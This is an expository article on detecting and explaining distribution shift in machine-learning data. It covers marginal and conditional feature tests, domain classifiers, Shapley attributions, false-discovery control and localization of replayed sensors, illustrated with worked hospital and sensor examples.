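# Explaining a detected distribution shift: which features, conditional distributions and subgroups changed

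## What a shift alarm leaves unanswered

Distribution shift is a difference between two sets of data that someone expected to be alike. The older set, called the *source*, is usually the data used to build or last check a statistical model. The newer set, called the *target*, has come in since. The same two terms also refer to the probability distributions behind the data. Papers on data streams, in which records arrive one after another, call a shift "concept drift". The causes are often mundane, such as a worn sensor, a change in a hospital's patients, or a software update that changes the units of a column.

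Statisticians have many ways to detect a distribution shift, but the study of how to explain one is newer. An explanation may name the features or relationships that changed, describe how the data moved, identify the affected records, or estimate how much each of several causes contributed to a rise in a model's error. It is meant for the operator, the person who receives the alarm and must decide how to respond. In *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, Kulinski and Inouye (2023) criticized most earlier work for stopping at detection and assuming that the operator could understand and handle any shift it found.

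### How a test raises the alarm

The standard detector is a two-sample test, which uses a sample from the source and one from the target to test the null hypothesis that the two distributions are equal. The tester computes a statistic that grows with the difference between the samples. For a single numerical variable, this is often the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative curves. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. When the p-value falls below a preset threshold, commonly 0.05, the tester rejects the null hypothesis, and an automatic monitoring system sends an alarm.

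A small p-value is evidence that some difference exists, but it is a poor measure of the difference's size because it also depends on the number of records. With enough records, even a trivial difference produces a tiny p-value, while a serious one can go undetected when records are few. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* tested three detectors on hospital images and found that detection depended heavily on sample size.

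Some alarms are also false. At a threshold of 0.05, a valid test wrongly detects a shift in unchanged data one time in twenty, so a system that tests 100 features every day will produce about five false alarms a day unless it corrects for the number of tests. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), which simulated 30-day monitoring cycles, describes the usual result as alarm fatigue, in which engineers begin to ignore the signals or switch them off.

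### A hospital example and the types of shift

Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts "no readmission" for every patient. This crude model keeps the arithmetic simple because its error rate always equals the readmission rate. The patients belong to two groups, A and B.

| Group | Share of patients, source | Share of patients, target | Readmission (= model error), source | Readmission (= model error), target |
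|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| All patients | 100% | 100% | 14% | 25% |

A test on the group column would easily reject the hypothesis of no shift, because group A would drop from about 800 to about 500 in samples of 1,000 patients.

X denotes the inputs, here the patient's group, and Y denotes the outcome, here readmission. The *marginal distribution* P(X) is the distribution of X with every other variable ignored. In the source, it is 80% A and 20% B. The *conditional distribution* P(Y|X) is the distribution of Y given the value of X. For group B, the probability of readmission is 30% in the source and 40% in the target. Together, P(X) and P(Y|X) determine the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, P(X,Y) = P(X)P(Y|X).

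A *covariate shift* is a change in P(X), and in the pure case P(Y|X) does not change. An *outcome shift* is a change in P(Y|X). Papers on data streams call these virtual drift and real drift, and many other papers call an outcome shift "concept shift". Factoring the joint distribution as P(Y)P(X|Y) gives another type, *label shift*, in which P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not. For example, more patients come back, but those who do are the same sort of people as before.

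The hospital has a covariate shift, in the mix of patients, and an outcome shift confined to group B. Its readmission rate rises from 14% to 25%, but this is not a label shift, because group A's share of the readmitted patients falls from 57% to 20%. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that different sources of shift in clinical data occur together more often than not. For instance, new eligibility criteria for a study can change the inputs, the outcome rate and the relation between them all at once.

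### Repair, retrain, collect data or do nothing

An operator who receives a shift alarm can repair something upstream of the model, retrain the model, collect more data, or do nothing, but can't tell from the p-value which to choose.

A shift alarm does not identify what needs repair. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that predicts which customers are about to leave. If recorded customer activity falls, customers may really be less active, and the model may need retraining. But the software that reads the activity logs may instead be failing on some lines, in which case an engineer should fix the software and leave the model alone. A test on the activity column gives the same result in both cases. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* describes the same ambiguity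 in clinical data, where a covariate shift can come from a new way of measuring a predictor or from a new intake of patients whose disease is more or less severe. Practitioners in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) found shifts easy to detect but hard to sort into technical failures and benign changes.

*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) recommends retraining after an outcome shift, and reweighting the training records or recalibrating the model after a covariate shift. Where source and target barely overlap, it recommends collecting more data, because the existing records cannot settle whether P(Y|X) has changed. Oda tested the value of such a diagnosis on simulated streams of 20,000 records, each with a change halfway through. Retraining after every alarm raised accuracy from 0.604 to 0.862 on one kind of outcome shift and from 0.867 to 0.917 on another. On a pure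 covariate shift, it used 2,000 labelled records and raised accuracy only from 0.894 to 0.896.

These are artificial streams in a single-author preprint, and the rule is too simple for the hospital. A covariate shift can raise a model's error without any outcome shift, if more of the records now come from a group for which the model predicts poorly. Retraining also doesn't always fix an outcome shift. Even at a readmission rate of 40%, most patients in group B do not return, so a model retrained to minimize errors using only the patient's group will still predict "no readmission" for everybody. To improve on this, the hospital would have to record more about its patients.

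Sometimes the operator should do nothing after an alarm, because the inputs can shift without harming the model's performance. In the fraud data of *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), the inputs shifted, but a classifier trained on the earlier period showed no statistically significant drop in performance in any of four later windows of 59,054 records each. Performance can also drop without triggering an alarm if the operator monitors only the inputs. The simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) changed P(Y|X) and left the inputs as they were. The classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, while Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests gave p-values well above 0.05 at every step.

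### The questions after an alarm

Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *One or two things we know about concept drift*, a survey of methods for locating and explaining drift, list five questions about a shift: whether it happened, when, how much, where and what. Detection deals with whether, when and how much. For an operator, "where" and "what" break up into more specific questions:

- Which features changed? In the hospital, the mix of groups did.
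- Which conditional distribution changed? Readmission given group B did, and readmission given group A did not.
- How did the data move? An answer might be that every blood-pressure reading went up by five units. A function that moves the source points so that together they resemble the target data is a *transport map*.
- Which records does the shift affect?
- Which subgroups does it affect? A *subgroup* is a set of records that fit a rule or description, such as "patients over 70". Some algorithms search instead for *slices*, sets of records on which a model makes many errors and which ought to share one description.
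- Did a model get worse, and which part of the shift is to blame?

*Localization* means identifying the features, conditional distributions, records or regions in which a shift lies. *Attribution* means dividing a measured change, such as the hospital's 11-point rise in error, among possible causes.

An answer to one of these questions can be useless for another. Hinder and colleagues give the example of a degrading sensor, which distorts every record after the fault begins. A list of affected records would contain every recent record, but the operator needs to know which measurement went wrong and how.

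A shift alarm does not show whether the model got worse, which is the question that bears most directly on what to do next. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) accordingly defines a harmful shift as one that degrades performance excessively relative to the source. Measuring error on the target data requires outcomes, which often arrive late or cost money. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) suggested a check that needs fewer labels: have someone label only the records that look most characteristic of the target, then count the model's mistakes on them. This gives a warning, but it cannot give the error rate on the whole target because the labeled records are deliberately unrepresentative.

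### The domain classifier and the Shapley value

Two devices turn up in many methods of explanation.

A *domain classifier* is a model trained to tell source records from target records. Rabanser and colleagues split both datasets in half, labeled source records 0 and target records 1, and trained the classifier on one half of each. They measured its accuracy on the held-out halves. With equal numbers of source and target records, a classifier that has learned nothing scores about 50%, so an accuracy reliably above 50% shows that the distributions differ. In the hospital, the best classifier based only on group would call every A patient "source" and every B patient "target". It would be right for 80% of the source patients and 50% of the target patients, an accuracy of 65%.

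Hinder and colleagues prove that a stream has drift if and only if the data and the time of observation are statistically dependent, so the data carry some information about when they were collected. Likewise, an outcome shift exists if and only if Y still depends on time once X is known. A classifier that predicts time from X alone therefore cannot detect an outcome shift. In Oda's benchmark, a domain classifier on the inputs detected the covariate shift within 1,000 records but missed every pure outcome shift.

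The domain classifier is attractive for explaining a shift because people can examine it. They can see which features it relies on, or rank the records by its confidence that they belong to the target data. Rabanser and colleagues used such a ranking to show users typical shifted records.

The *Shapley value* comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. It is a contributor's average marginal effect over all orders in which one can add the contributors. Say that contributor 1 alone produces an effect of 4, contributor 2 alone an effect of 3, and both together an effect of 9. Contributor 1 adds 4 if it comes first and 9 − 3 = 6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 5. Contributor 2 adds 3 or 5, and its value is 4. For a set N of n contributors, with v(S) for the effect of a subset S, the general formula is

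$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before contributor i. The values always add up to the total effect, here 5 + 4 = 9, which is why we use them when individual effects overlap or reinforce each other.

The Shapley formula does not specify what the contributors are or what v measures. If the contributors are the input features of a domain classifier, the values show how much each feature helps to tell source from target. Leest and colleagues describe a version in which the contributors are marginal and conditional distributions. An analyst replaces some of the source distributions with their target versions, records how much the result changes, and repeats this for other subsets. The same shift can therefore yield quite different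 Shapley values, each correct for its own choice of v.

### Why an explanation is harder than an alarm

Several explanations can fit the same pair of samples. Group A's share of the hospital's patients falls from 80% to 50%. This could happen if a new clinic sent in many more B patients while the number of A patients held steady, or if most A patients went to another hospital while the number of B patients held steady. Two samples of 1,000 records each cannot distinguish these cases. The hospital's change also has two complete descriptions in terms of distributions. One is that the mix of groups changed and group B became riskier. The other is that readmissions became more common and the mix of groups among readmitted patients changed. Both reproduce the table exactly, so choosing between them requires knowledge from outside the data, such as the fact that a patient belongs to a group before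 being readmitted.

Transport maps have the same problem. If the source contains patients aged 40 and 60 and the target contains patients aged 50 and 70, one map adds ten years to everyone, and another turns the 40-year-olds into 70-year-olds and the 60-year-olds into 50-year-olds. Kulinski and Inouye accept that any useful map must rest on an assumption, and they assume that points move as little as possible. They also warn that readers may mistake such explanations for causal ones, when hidden factors may have produced the change.

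An explanation also needs more information than an alarm. Hinder and colleagues observe that one changed feature is enough for a detector, whereas a full explanation may have to cover how all the changed features interact. Sometimes only the correlation between features changes, and every feature looks normal by itself. An explanation that involves P(Y|X) needs outcomes as well as inputs. When Oda delayed the labels in the simulated streams by 1,000 and then 2,000 records, outcome shifts were detected later by exactly those amounts, and the detection of covariate shifts did not change. In *Conceptualizing Concept Drift*, Roberts, Hinder and colleagues (2025) still called proper explanation "widely unsolved" for high-dimensional data such as images.

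Hinder and colleagues call drift explanation an "inherently ill-defined problem". They argue that no formal definition of an explanation is possible because people in different fields want different things from one, and they welcome having many methods, each for a different use. That seems right for the broad question of what happened, but it is too pessimistic for many narrower questions. If outcomes are available, the questions of whether P(Y|X) changed in group B and whether the model's error rose have definite answers. A method that addresses such a question can be right or wrong, so researchers can test it by planting a known change in a dataset and counting how often the method finds it. This test does not measure whether the answer is useful to the operator.

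## Testing each feature, alone and given the others

The simplest way to find which features changed is to run a two-sample test, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, on each feature's marginal distribution. An operator with 100 features gets 100 p-values and looks first at the features with the smallest p-values.

The *Bonferroni correction* limits the probability of any false alarm by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. If each of K tests has a false-alarm probability of at most α/K, the probability of one or more false alarms is at most K × α/K = α. With 100 features and α = 0.05, a feature's p-value must fall below 0.0005 to be significant. Rabanser and colleagues chose this correction because the bound holds however the features depend on one another, while less strict corrections typically need assumptions about the dependence.

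The stricter threshold makes real shifts harder to detect, but in their image experiments the loss was small. On raw pixels with 100 target images, the corrected per-pixel tests had a detection accuracy of 0.36, compared with 0.28 for a test based on *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a distance between two whole joint distributions. With 1,000 images, the accuracies were 0.54 and 0.55. The per-pixel tests even found a difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. The p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of about 6 × 10⁻⁵, yet the difference did not harm the classifier.

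Many companies use the *population stability index* (PSI) instead of a p-value. For a feature whose categories c have source shares p_c and target shares q_c,

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_c (p_c - q_c)\,\log\frac{p_c}{q_c}.$$

By convention, a PSI below 0.10 means little change, and a PSI of 0.25 or more means action is needed. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, objects that these cut-offs don't depend on the number of records or categories. Building on work by Yurdakul and Naranjo, Ba gives the distribution of PSI when nothing has changed. If the source is much larger than a target batch of m records, m × PSI approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, whose mean is the number of categories minus one. A feature cut into ten bins therefore has an average PSI of about 9/50 = 0.18 in unchanged batches of 50 records.

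That helps to explain a result in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, which used the PSI to monitor 14 features, with ten bins per feature and an alarm threshold of 0.2. The PSI gave a false alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50, but on fewer than two days with batches of 200. The paper also reports that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced the false alarms of the statistical tests, but its tables give identical counts with and without the correction, so the experiment doesn't show whether the correction helps.

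### What marginal tests miss

Testing each feature alone cannot detect a shift that leaves the marginal distributions unchanged, even with a bigger sample or a better threshold. *Feature Shift Detection* (Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye, 2021) considers a sensor network in which an attacker controls some sensors and cannot see the rest. To avoid notice, the attacker replays old readings from a captured sensor. The replayed readings have the usual distribution, so a marginal test cannot detect the attack, but they no longer rise and fall with the readings of nearby sensors.

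The attack replaces the source distribution p with

$$q(x) = p(x_j)\,p(x_{-j}),$$

where x_j is the captured sensor's reading and x_{−j} stands for the readings of all the others. Anyone can simulate it by shuffling one column of a table. A database error that attaches a column's values to the wrong records would have the same effect, with no attacker involved.

### The conditional test

Kulinski and colleagues therefore test each feature given all the others. The null hypothesis for feature j is

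$$H_0:\quad q(x_j \mid x_{-j}) = p(x_j \mid x_{-j}) \quad \text{for every value of } x_{-j}.$$

If the null hypothesis holds, the other features predict feature j in the same way and with the same uncertainty in the source and the target. When the features are independent, the test reduces to a marginal test.

The test statistic is the *expected conditional distance*,

$$\gamma_j = \mathbb{E}_{x_{-j}}\bigl[\phi\bigl(p(x_j \mid x_{-j}),\; q(x_j \mid x_{-j})\bigr)\bigr],$$

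where φ is some measure of the difference between two distributions. An analyst fixes the other features at some setting, measures how much the two conditional distributions of x_j differ there, and averages over many settings. Kulinski and colleagues used 30 settings from each dataset. The difficulty is that the conditional distributions are unknown, and few records if any will match a given setting exactly.

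One solution is to use nearest neighbours. The analyst finds the k source records and the k target records whose other features are closest to the setting, and computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic between the two groups' values of x_j. This requires no assumption about the shape of the distributions. With many features, though, even the nearest records may be far from the setting and represent it poorly.

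The alternative is to fit a model of the joint density to each dataset and derive the conditional distributions from it. For a multivariate Gaussian, a formula gives these distributions. Kulinski and colleagues drew 1,000 values from each fitted conditional distribution and again computed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. A deep density model, a neural network that returns the density at any point, usually has no such formula. The analyst has to evaluate the joint density at M values of x_j with the other features fixed, then rescale the results so that they form a distribution. Doing this for all d features takes on the order of M × d evaluations for each setting of the features.

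Kulinski and colleagues avoid most of this work by comparing slopes instead of densities. The *score* of a density is the gradient of its logarithm with respect to the data, a list of d partial derivatives. By the definition of a conditional density,

$$\log p(x_j \mid x_{-j}) = \log p(x) - \log p(x_{-j}).$$

The last term does not contain x_j, so it vanishes when we differentiate with respect to x_j:

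$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\log p(x_j \mid x_{-j}) = \frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\log p(x).$$

The right-hand side is the jth component of the joint score, so a single gradient of the log density contains the conditional scores of all d features. With a neural network, computing this gradient takes one forward and one backward pass.

Little is lost by comparing slopes. If two conditional log densities have the same slope everywhere, they differ only by a constant, and because each density must integrate to one, the constant is zero. The statistic for feature j is the squared difference in slope,

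$$\gamma_j = \mathbb{E}_{p}\bigl[\Delta_j(x)^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\Delta_j(x)^2\bigr], \qquad \Delta_j(x) = \frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\log p(x) - \frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\log q(x),$$

with fitted models in place of p and q. This is the Fisher divergence, taken one feature at a time.

The analyst still needs to know how large γ_j can get by chance. Kulinski and colleagues use bootstrapping: they pool the source and target records and draw pairs of new datasets from the pool. Both datasets in a pair come from the same pool, so any difference between them is due to chance. The analyst refits the models to each pair and recomputes every γ_j. The threshold for feature j is the value that the recomputed γ_j exceeds in only a fraction α/d of the pairs, which again applies the Bonferroni correction. For 25 sensors and α = 0.05, the fraction is 0.002.

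The procedure then has two stages. The *detection* stage raises an alarm if any γ_j exceeds its threshold. The *localization* stage runs only after an alarm and selects the sensor with the largest γ_j, regardless of the thresholds. If an operator has time to inspect k sensors, it selects the k with the largest γ_j.

### A worked example with three sensors

A small example shows why it is necessary to rank the sensors after testing them all, instead of listing the ones that failed. Three sensors have Gaussian readings with mean 0 and variance 1, and each pair has a correlation of 0.8. In the target, an attacker has replaced sensor 3 with an independent replay. Sensors 1 and 2 work as before and still have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. All three marginal distributions are unchanged.

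The score of a Gaussian with mean 0 and covariance matrix Σ is −Σ⁻¹x. Here the inverse covariance matrices are approximately

$$\Sigma_p^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 3.46 & -1.54 & -1.54\\ -1.54 & 3.46 & -1.54\\ -1.54 & -1.54 & 3.46\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_q^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.78 & -2.22 & 0\\ -2.22 & 2.78 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Subtracting the target score from the source score gives

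$$\Delta_3 = 1.54x_1 + 1.54x_2 - 2.46x_3, \qquad \Delta_1 = \Delta_2 = -0.68x_1 - 0.68x_2 + 1.54x_3.$$

The last step is to square these differences and average them under each distribution.

| Sensor | Average under p | Average under q | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (working) | 0.68 | 4.05 | 4.7 |
| 2 (working) | 0.68 | 4.05 | 4.7 |
| 3 (replayed) | 2.46 | 14.58 | 17.0 |

Sensor 3 has by far the largest statistic, but the other two are well above zero. In the source, the best prediction of sensor 1 is 0.44 times the sum of the other two readings, with a variance of 0.29 around it. In the target, sensor 3 no longer helps predict sensor 1, so the best prediction is 0.8 times the reading of sensor 2, with a variance of 0.36. The conditional distribution of sensor 1 has therefore changed, although sensor 1 itself has not. The null hypothesis is false for all three sensors, and with enough data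 the test will reject it for all three, so an operator who replaced every sensor that failed the test would discard two working ones.

The problem is less severe in sparse networks. If two sensors are independent given all the other readings, replaying one does not change the conditional distribution of the other. A replay therefore changes the conditional distributions of only the captured sensor and those directly dependent on it.

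Ranking can also fail. With only two sensors, a replay changes both conditional distributions, and Kulinski and colleagues concede that one cannot then tell from the data which sensor was compromised. In the three-sensor network, suppose the attacker instead replays sensors 1 and 2 together from one old recording. They stay correlated with each other and lose only their correlation with sensor 3. The target distribution is the same as in the example, so the method again identifies sensor 3 as compromised, although it is now the only sensor that works. The ranking therefore depends on the assumption that the compromised sensors are the smaller group.

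### Results on simulated sensors

Kulinski and colleagues simulated 25 sensors with four patterns of dependence: every sensor linked to every other, a ring, a grid, and random links. The readings clustered at both ends of their range, so the Gaussian model that two of the methods used was wrong for these data. They ran 600 trials for each setting, and in half of them one sensor's readings were a replay.

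The researchers controlled the difficulty through the *mutual information* between a sensor in the middle of the network and all the others, which measures how much the other readings reveal about that sensor. For Gaussian variables, and with natural logarithms, a mutual information of 0.2 means that the other sensors explain about 33% of the sensor's variance, and 0.01 means that they explain about 2%. In the three-sensor example, the mutual information is 0.62, or 71% of the variance, so the simulated problems are all harder than that one.

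A trial counted as a success only if the method raised an alarm and named the right sensor. *Precision* is the share of the method's detections that were correct, and *recall* is the share of replayed sensors that it found. The table gives precision, then recall, averaged over the four patterns.

| Mutual information | Score, Gaussian model | Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Gaussian model | Kolmogorov–Smirnov, nearest neighbours | Marginal Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
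|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.93 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.65 / 0.82 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 / 0.86 | 0.92 / 0.73 | 0.61 / 0.70 | 0.50 / 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.87 / 0.55 | 0.86 / 0.46 | 0.56 / 0.52 | 0.25 / 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.61 / 0.13 | 0.58 / 0.10 | 0.48 / 0.36 | 0.25 / 0.00 |
| Seconds per test | 0.044 | 1.408 | 2.246 | 0.200 |

The marginal tests had zero recall because shuffling a column leaves its marginal distribution unchanged. This confirms the argument for conditional tests, but it is no reason to drop marginal tests for ordinary faults, such as a sensor that reads five degrees too high.

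The score method is accurate when the sensors are fairly informative about one another, and it is about 30 times faster than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov version with the same Gaussian model. Its recall falls steeply as the dependence between sensors weakens. At a dependence level of 0.01, it finds about one replayed sensor in eight, while the nearest-neighbour method finds more than a third, but more than half of the nearest-neighbour method's detections are wrong.

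Part of the difficulty is not knowing which sensor to check. When the analyst had to check only one given sensor, the score method's recall was 0.88 instead of 0.55 at a mutual information of 0.05, but still only 0.20 at 0.01.

Identifying several compromised sensors at once is harder. Kulinski and colleagues let the attacker replay three sensors and set the method to identify three. At a mutual information of 0.2, the detection stage caught every attack. The localization stage had a precision of 0.71 to 0.74 and a recall of 0.78 to 0.81 on the three regular patterns, but a precision of only 0.44 and a recall of 0.50 on the random one. An operator who checks the three listed sensors will often find that only one or two were compromised.

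Detection and localization also work better with different amounts of data. In one experiment, the researchers moved a window along a simulated time series and tested it every 50 records. In the fully linked network with three replayed sensors, a window of 200 records gave a detection precision of 0.87 but a localization recall of only 0.21. With 1,000 records, detection precision fell to 0.60 and localization recall rose to 0.76.

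### What happens when the data drift naturally

The method performed poorly on real time series. Kulinski and colleagues tested it on household energy use, readings from gas sensors in a home, and daily COVID-19 deaths in the ten American jurisdictions with the highest totals. They shuffled one randomly chosen series in half of the trials. The table gives the precision and recall of the detection stage, in percent.

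| Data | Ordinary bootstrap, records in order | Time-aware bootstrap, records in order | Time-aware bootstrap, records shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 50 / 100 | 17 / 9 | 75 / 96 |
| Gas | 50 / 100 | 11 / 2 | 76 / 100 |
| COVID-19 | 50 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 75 / 83 |

A recall of 100% with a precision of 50% means that the method raised an alarm in every trial, with or without an attack. In a sense these alarms were correct. Energy use changes with the time of day and the season, so two successive stretches of data have different distributions, and the null hypothesis is false even without an attack.

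The researchers then set the threshold from pairs of successive stretches of clean data, to allow for the usual amount of drift. This *time-aware bootstrap* raised the threshold enough to stop the constant alarms, but the method then missed nearly every attack. Replacing the Gaussian with a deep density model brought detection recall on the energy data back up to 63%, but the method identified the right series in only about 4% of the attacks.

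In the shuffled condition, the researchers mixed up the order of all the records before the test, which spread the natural drift evenly over source and target. With the time-aware bootstrap and the Gaussian model, the method then found the right series in 96% of attacks on the energy data, 75% on the gas data and 45% on the COVID-19 data. Real features can therefore depend on one another strongly enough for the test to work, but it might still fail in a live system, where records arrive in order.

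The ordinary bootstrap also seems to have set its thresholds too low. On the shuffled COVID-19 data, its precision of 67% and recall of 89% imply false alarms in about 44% of the clean trials. The researchers used only 50 bootstrap pairs there, too few to estimate a threshold that each of ten series should exceed by chance one time in 200.

An operator wants to know whether the target differs from the source more than usual. Answering that requires a model of how the data normally change over time, which Kulinski and colleagues left to later work.

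### Controlling false discoveries

The Bonferroni threshold limits the chance of a false alarm, but nothing limits the share of features that the localization stage lists wrongly. The standard measure of this share is the *false discovery rate*. If a procedure rejects R null hypotheses and V of them are true, the false discovery rate is the expected value of V/R, with V/R counted as zero when R is zero.

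The false discovery rate is usually controlled with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kα/M, and rejects the null hypotheses with the k smallest p-values. Suppose that five features have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.20 and 0.60. At α = 0.05, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.01, and only the first feature passes. The Benjamini–Hochberg limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, and the first three features pass.

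Ba applies this procedure to marginal tests of many categorical features at once. As Lee, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2025) explain in *Finding Distributions that Differ, with False Discovery Rate Control*, the procedure's guarantee requires the p-values to be independent or to have a particular kind of positive dependence. They construct p-values that provably meet this condition, but for comparing several groups, such as study sites, with one reference group. Features measured on the same records can depend on one another in many ways, so an analyst cannot assume that the p-values from testing them meet the condition.

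Testing the most suspicious features on the same data used to pick them exaggerates the evidence that they shifted. *Post Selection Inference with Incomplete Maximum Mean Discrepancy Estimator* (2018) corrects the tests for this selection, and *More Powerful Selective Kernel Tests for Feature Selection* (2019) aims to make such tests better at detecting real differences. Both test marginal distributions, so they would also miss a replayed sensor.

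*Knockoffs* control false discoveries when testing conditional hypotheses. For every feature, the analyst generates a synthetic copy that has the same dependence on the other features but no connection with the response once the real features are known. A selection procedure then chooses among the real features and the copies together. Choosing a copy is always a mistake, so the analyst can use the number of chosen copies to estimate how many of the chosen real features are mistakes. *Derandomized knockoffs* (2022) explains that the null hypothesis is that the response is independent of feature j given all the other features. If the response is the label "source" or "target", this is the hypothesis that Kulinski and colleagues test.

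The guarantee depends on how accurate the copies are. Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, proved that the false discovery rate can rise in proportion to the errors in estimating each feature's distribution given the rest. The copies are also random, so two runs on the same data can select different features. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) therefore combines the results of repeated runs. It uses knockoffs to select the features behind a change in P(Y|X), rather than to find which inputs changed.

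Even perfect control of the false discovery rate would not solve the three-sensor problem. All three conditional distributions changed, so a procedure that flagged all three sensors would make no false discoveries. But the operator needs to know which sensor to replace, and the guarantee only covers whether each conditional distribution changed.

*Feature Shift Localization Network* (Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues, 2025) starts closer to that need by defining the shifted features as the smallest set whose removal leaves no difference between source and target. In the example, removing sensor 3 leaves two sensors with a correlation of 0.8 in both datasets. Removing sensor 1 or sensor 2 instead leaves a pair whose correlation has fallen from 0.8 to zero, so the smallest set is sensor 3 alone. The definition still gives the wrong answer if the attacker replays sensors 1 and 2 together,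 because it too relies on the smaller group being at fault.

Their method, FSL-Net, is a neural network trained on 1,350 datasets with simulated shifts. It summarizes each feature in the source and the target, compares the summaries, and estimates the probability that each feature shifted. On test datasets with 8 to 198,473 features, its average F-1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.89. Methods that use only marginal distributions failed completely on shifts that changed only the correlations, while the conditional tests of Kulinski and colleagues could find them. FSL-Net scored well above those conditional tests overall, although they received the true number of shifted features and FSL-Net did not. It was about 36 times faster on average than DataFix, the classifier-based method of *Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction* (2023),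 at similar accuracy.

Part of FSL-Net's lead comes from speed. Barrabés and colleagues stopped every method after 30 hours and gave any that had not finished the lowest score among its competitors, which penalizes slow tests on large datasets. FSL-Net flags every feature whose estimated probability of having shifted is above 0.5, a cut-off that does not bound the false discovery rate. If the network is overconfident about a shift unlike those in its training data, it can flag any number of features that did not shift.

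## Ranking changed features with a classifier

The conditional test computes a separate statistic for each feature, whereas a domain classifier uses all the features together to tell source records from target records. The analyst drops columns such as dates and record numbers, which reveal which dataset a record came from, and then trains and tests the classifier as for detection. If its accuracy on the held-out records is reliably above chance, the analyst works out how much each feature contributes to that accuracy.

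The accuracy check is easy to skip because importance scores look much the same whether or not the classifier has learned anything. Many programs rescale the scores to add up to one, so some feature always comes first. With 1,000 held-out records, half from each dataset, a classifier that only guesses will score above 52.6% about one time in twenty, so an accuracy of 52% is no good reason to trust the ranking.

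The simplest measure of a feature's contribution is *permutation importance*. The analyst shuffles one column of the held-out records, runs the same classifier again and measures the drop in accuracy. In the hospital example, the classifier that used only the patient's group was right 65% of the time. Shuffling the group column removes its connection with the label, so accuracy falls to 50% and the group's importance is 15 percentage points.

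Shapley values are the main alternative. The value v(S) of a feature subset S can be the accuracy, above chance, of a classifier trained on only those features. An exact calculation requires a classifier for every subset, which is over a million for 20 features. Most software therefore trains a single classifier on all the features and simulates a missing feature by filling in values from other records. Either way, the scores describe the domain classifier, and a feature that is essential for telling old records from new ones can be irrelevant to the deployed model.

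### Copies and correlated features

Importance scores become misleading when features carry the same information. Suppose a dataset has a temperature column in Celsius and a humidity column, and both have shifted. A domain classifier reaches an accuracy of 80% from temperature alone, 76% from humidity alone and 88% from both. Now suppose we add a second column with the same temperatures in Fahrenheit. The table gives the importance of each column in percentage points, with v(S) computed by retraining.

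| Measure | Celsius | Fahrenheit | Humidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value before the copy is added | 21 | – | 17 |
| Shapley value after the copy is added | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| Accuracy lost by deleting the column and retraining, with the copy present | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The shift is the same, but temperature has dropped from first place to last. The two copies split the importance because each adds nothing once the other is present. Deleting one column and retraining is even worse, since the classifier performs just as well with the remaining copy and both appear useless.

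Permutation importance depends on which copy of a feature the classifier uses. If it uses only Celsius, the Fahrenheit column has zero importance even though it shifted just as much, and another training run may reverse the two. Shapley values for a single fixed classifier have the same defect. If the classifier uses several copies, permutation importance can miss the shift altogether. Suppose the hospital records the patient's group in three columns, and the classifier predicts "target" when at least two of them are B. Shuffling any one column leaves the other two in agreement, so the predictions don't change and all three columns have zero importance, even though the classifier uses only these columns and is right 65% of the time.

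Correlation can also give importance to a feature that has not shifted. Suppose an indoor and an outdoor thermometer have Gaussian readings with a correlation of 0.8, and a fault makes the indoor one read one standard deviation too high. The best classifier is right 69% of the time using the indoor reading alone and 50% using the outdoor reading alone. With both, it is right 80% of the time, because the outdoor reading helps to show what the indoor one should be. The outdoor thermometer therefore gets a Shapley value of about 5 points, compared with about 24 for the indoor one. As in the three-sensor network, a feature that is working correctly can help to reveal a fault in another.

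### Removing features and retraining

The analyst can reduce both problems by deleting the top feature, training a new classifier on the remaining features, and repeating until the classifier does no better than chance. In the temperature example, the analyst deletes humidity first. Accuracy then stays at 80% until both temperature columns are gone, so the final list contains all three features. In the thermometer example, the classifier does no better than chance once the indoor thermometer is deleted, so the outdoor one stays off the list.

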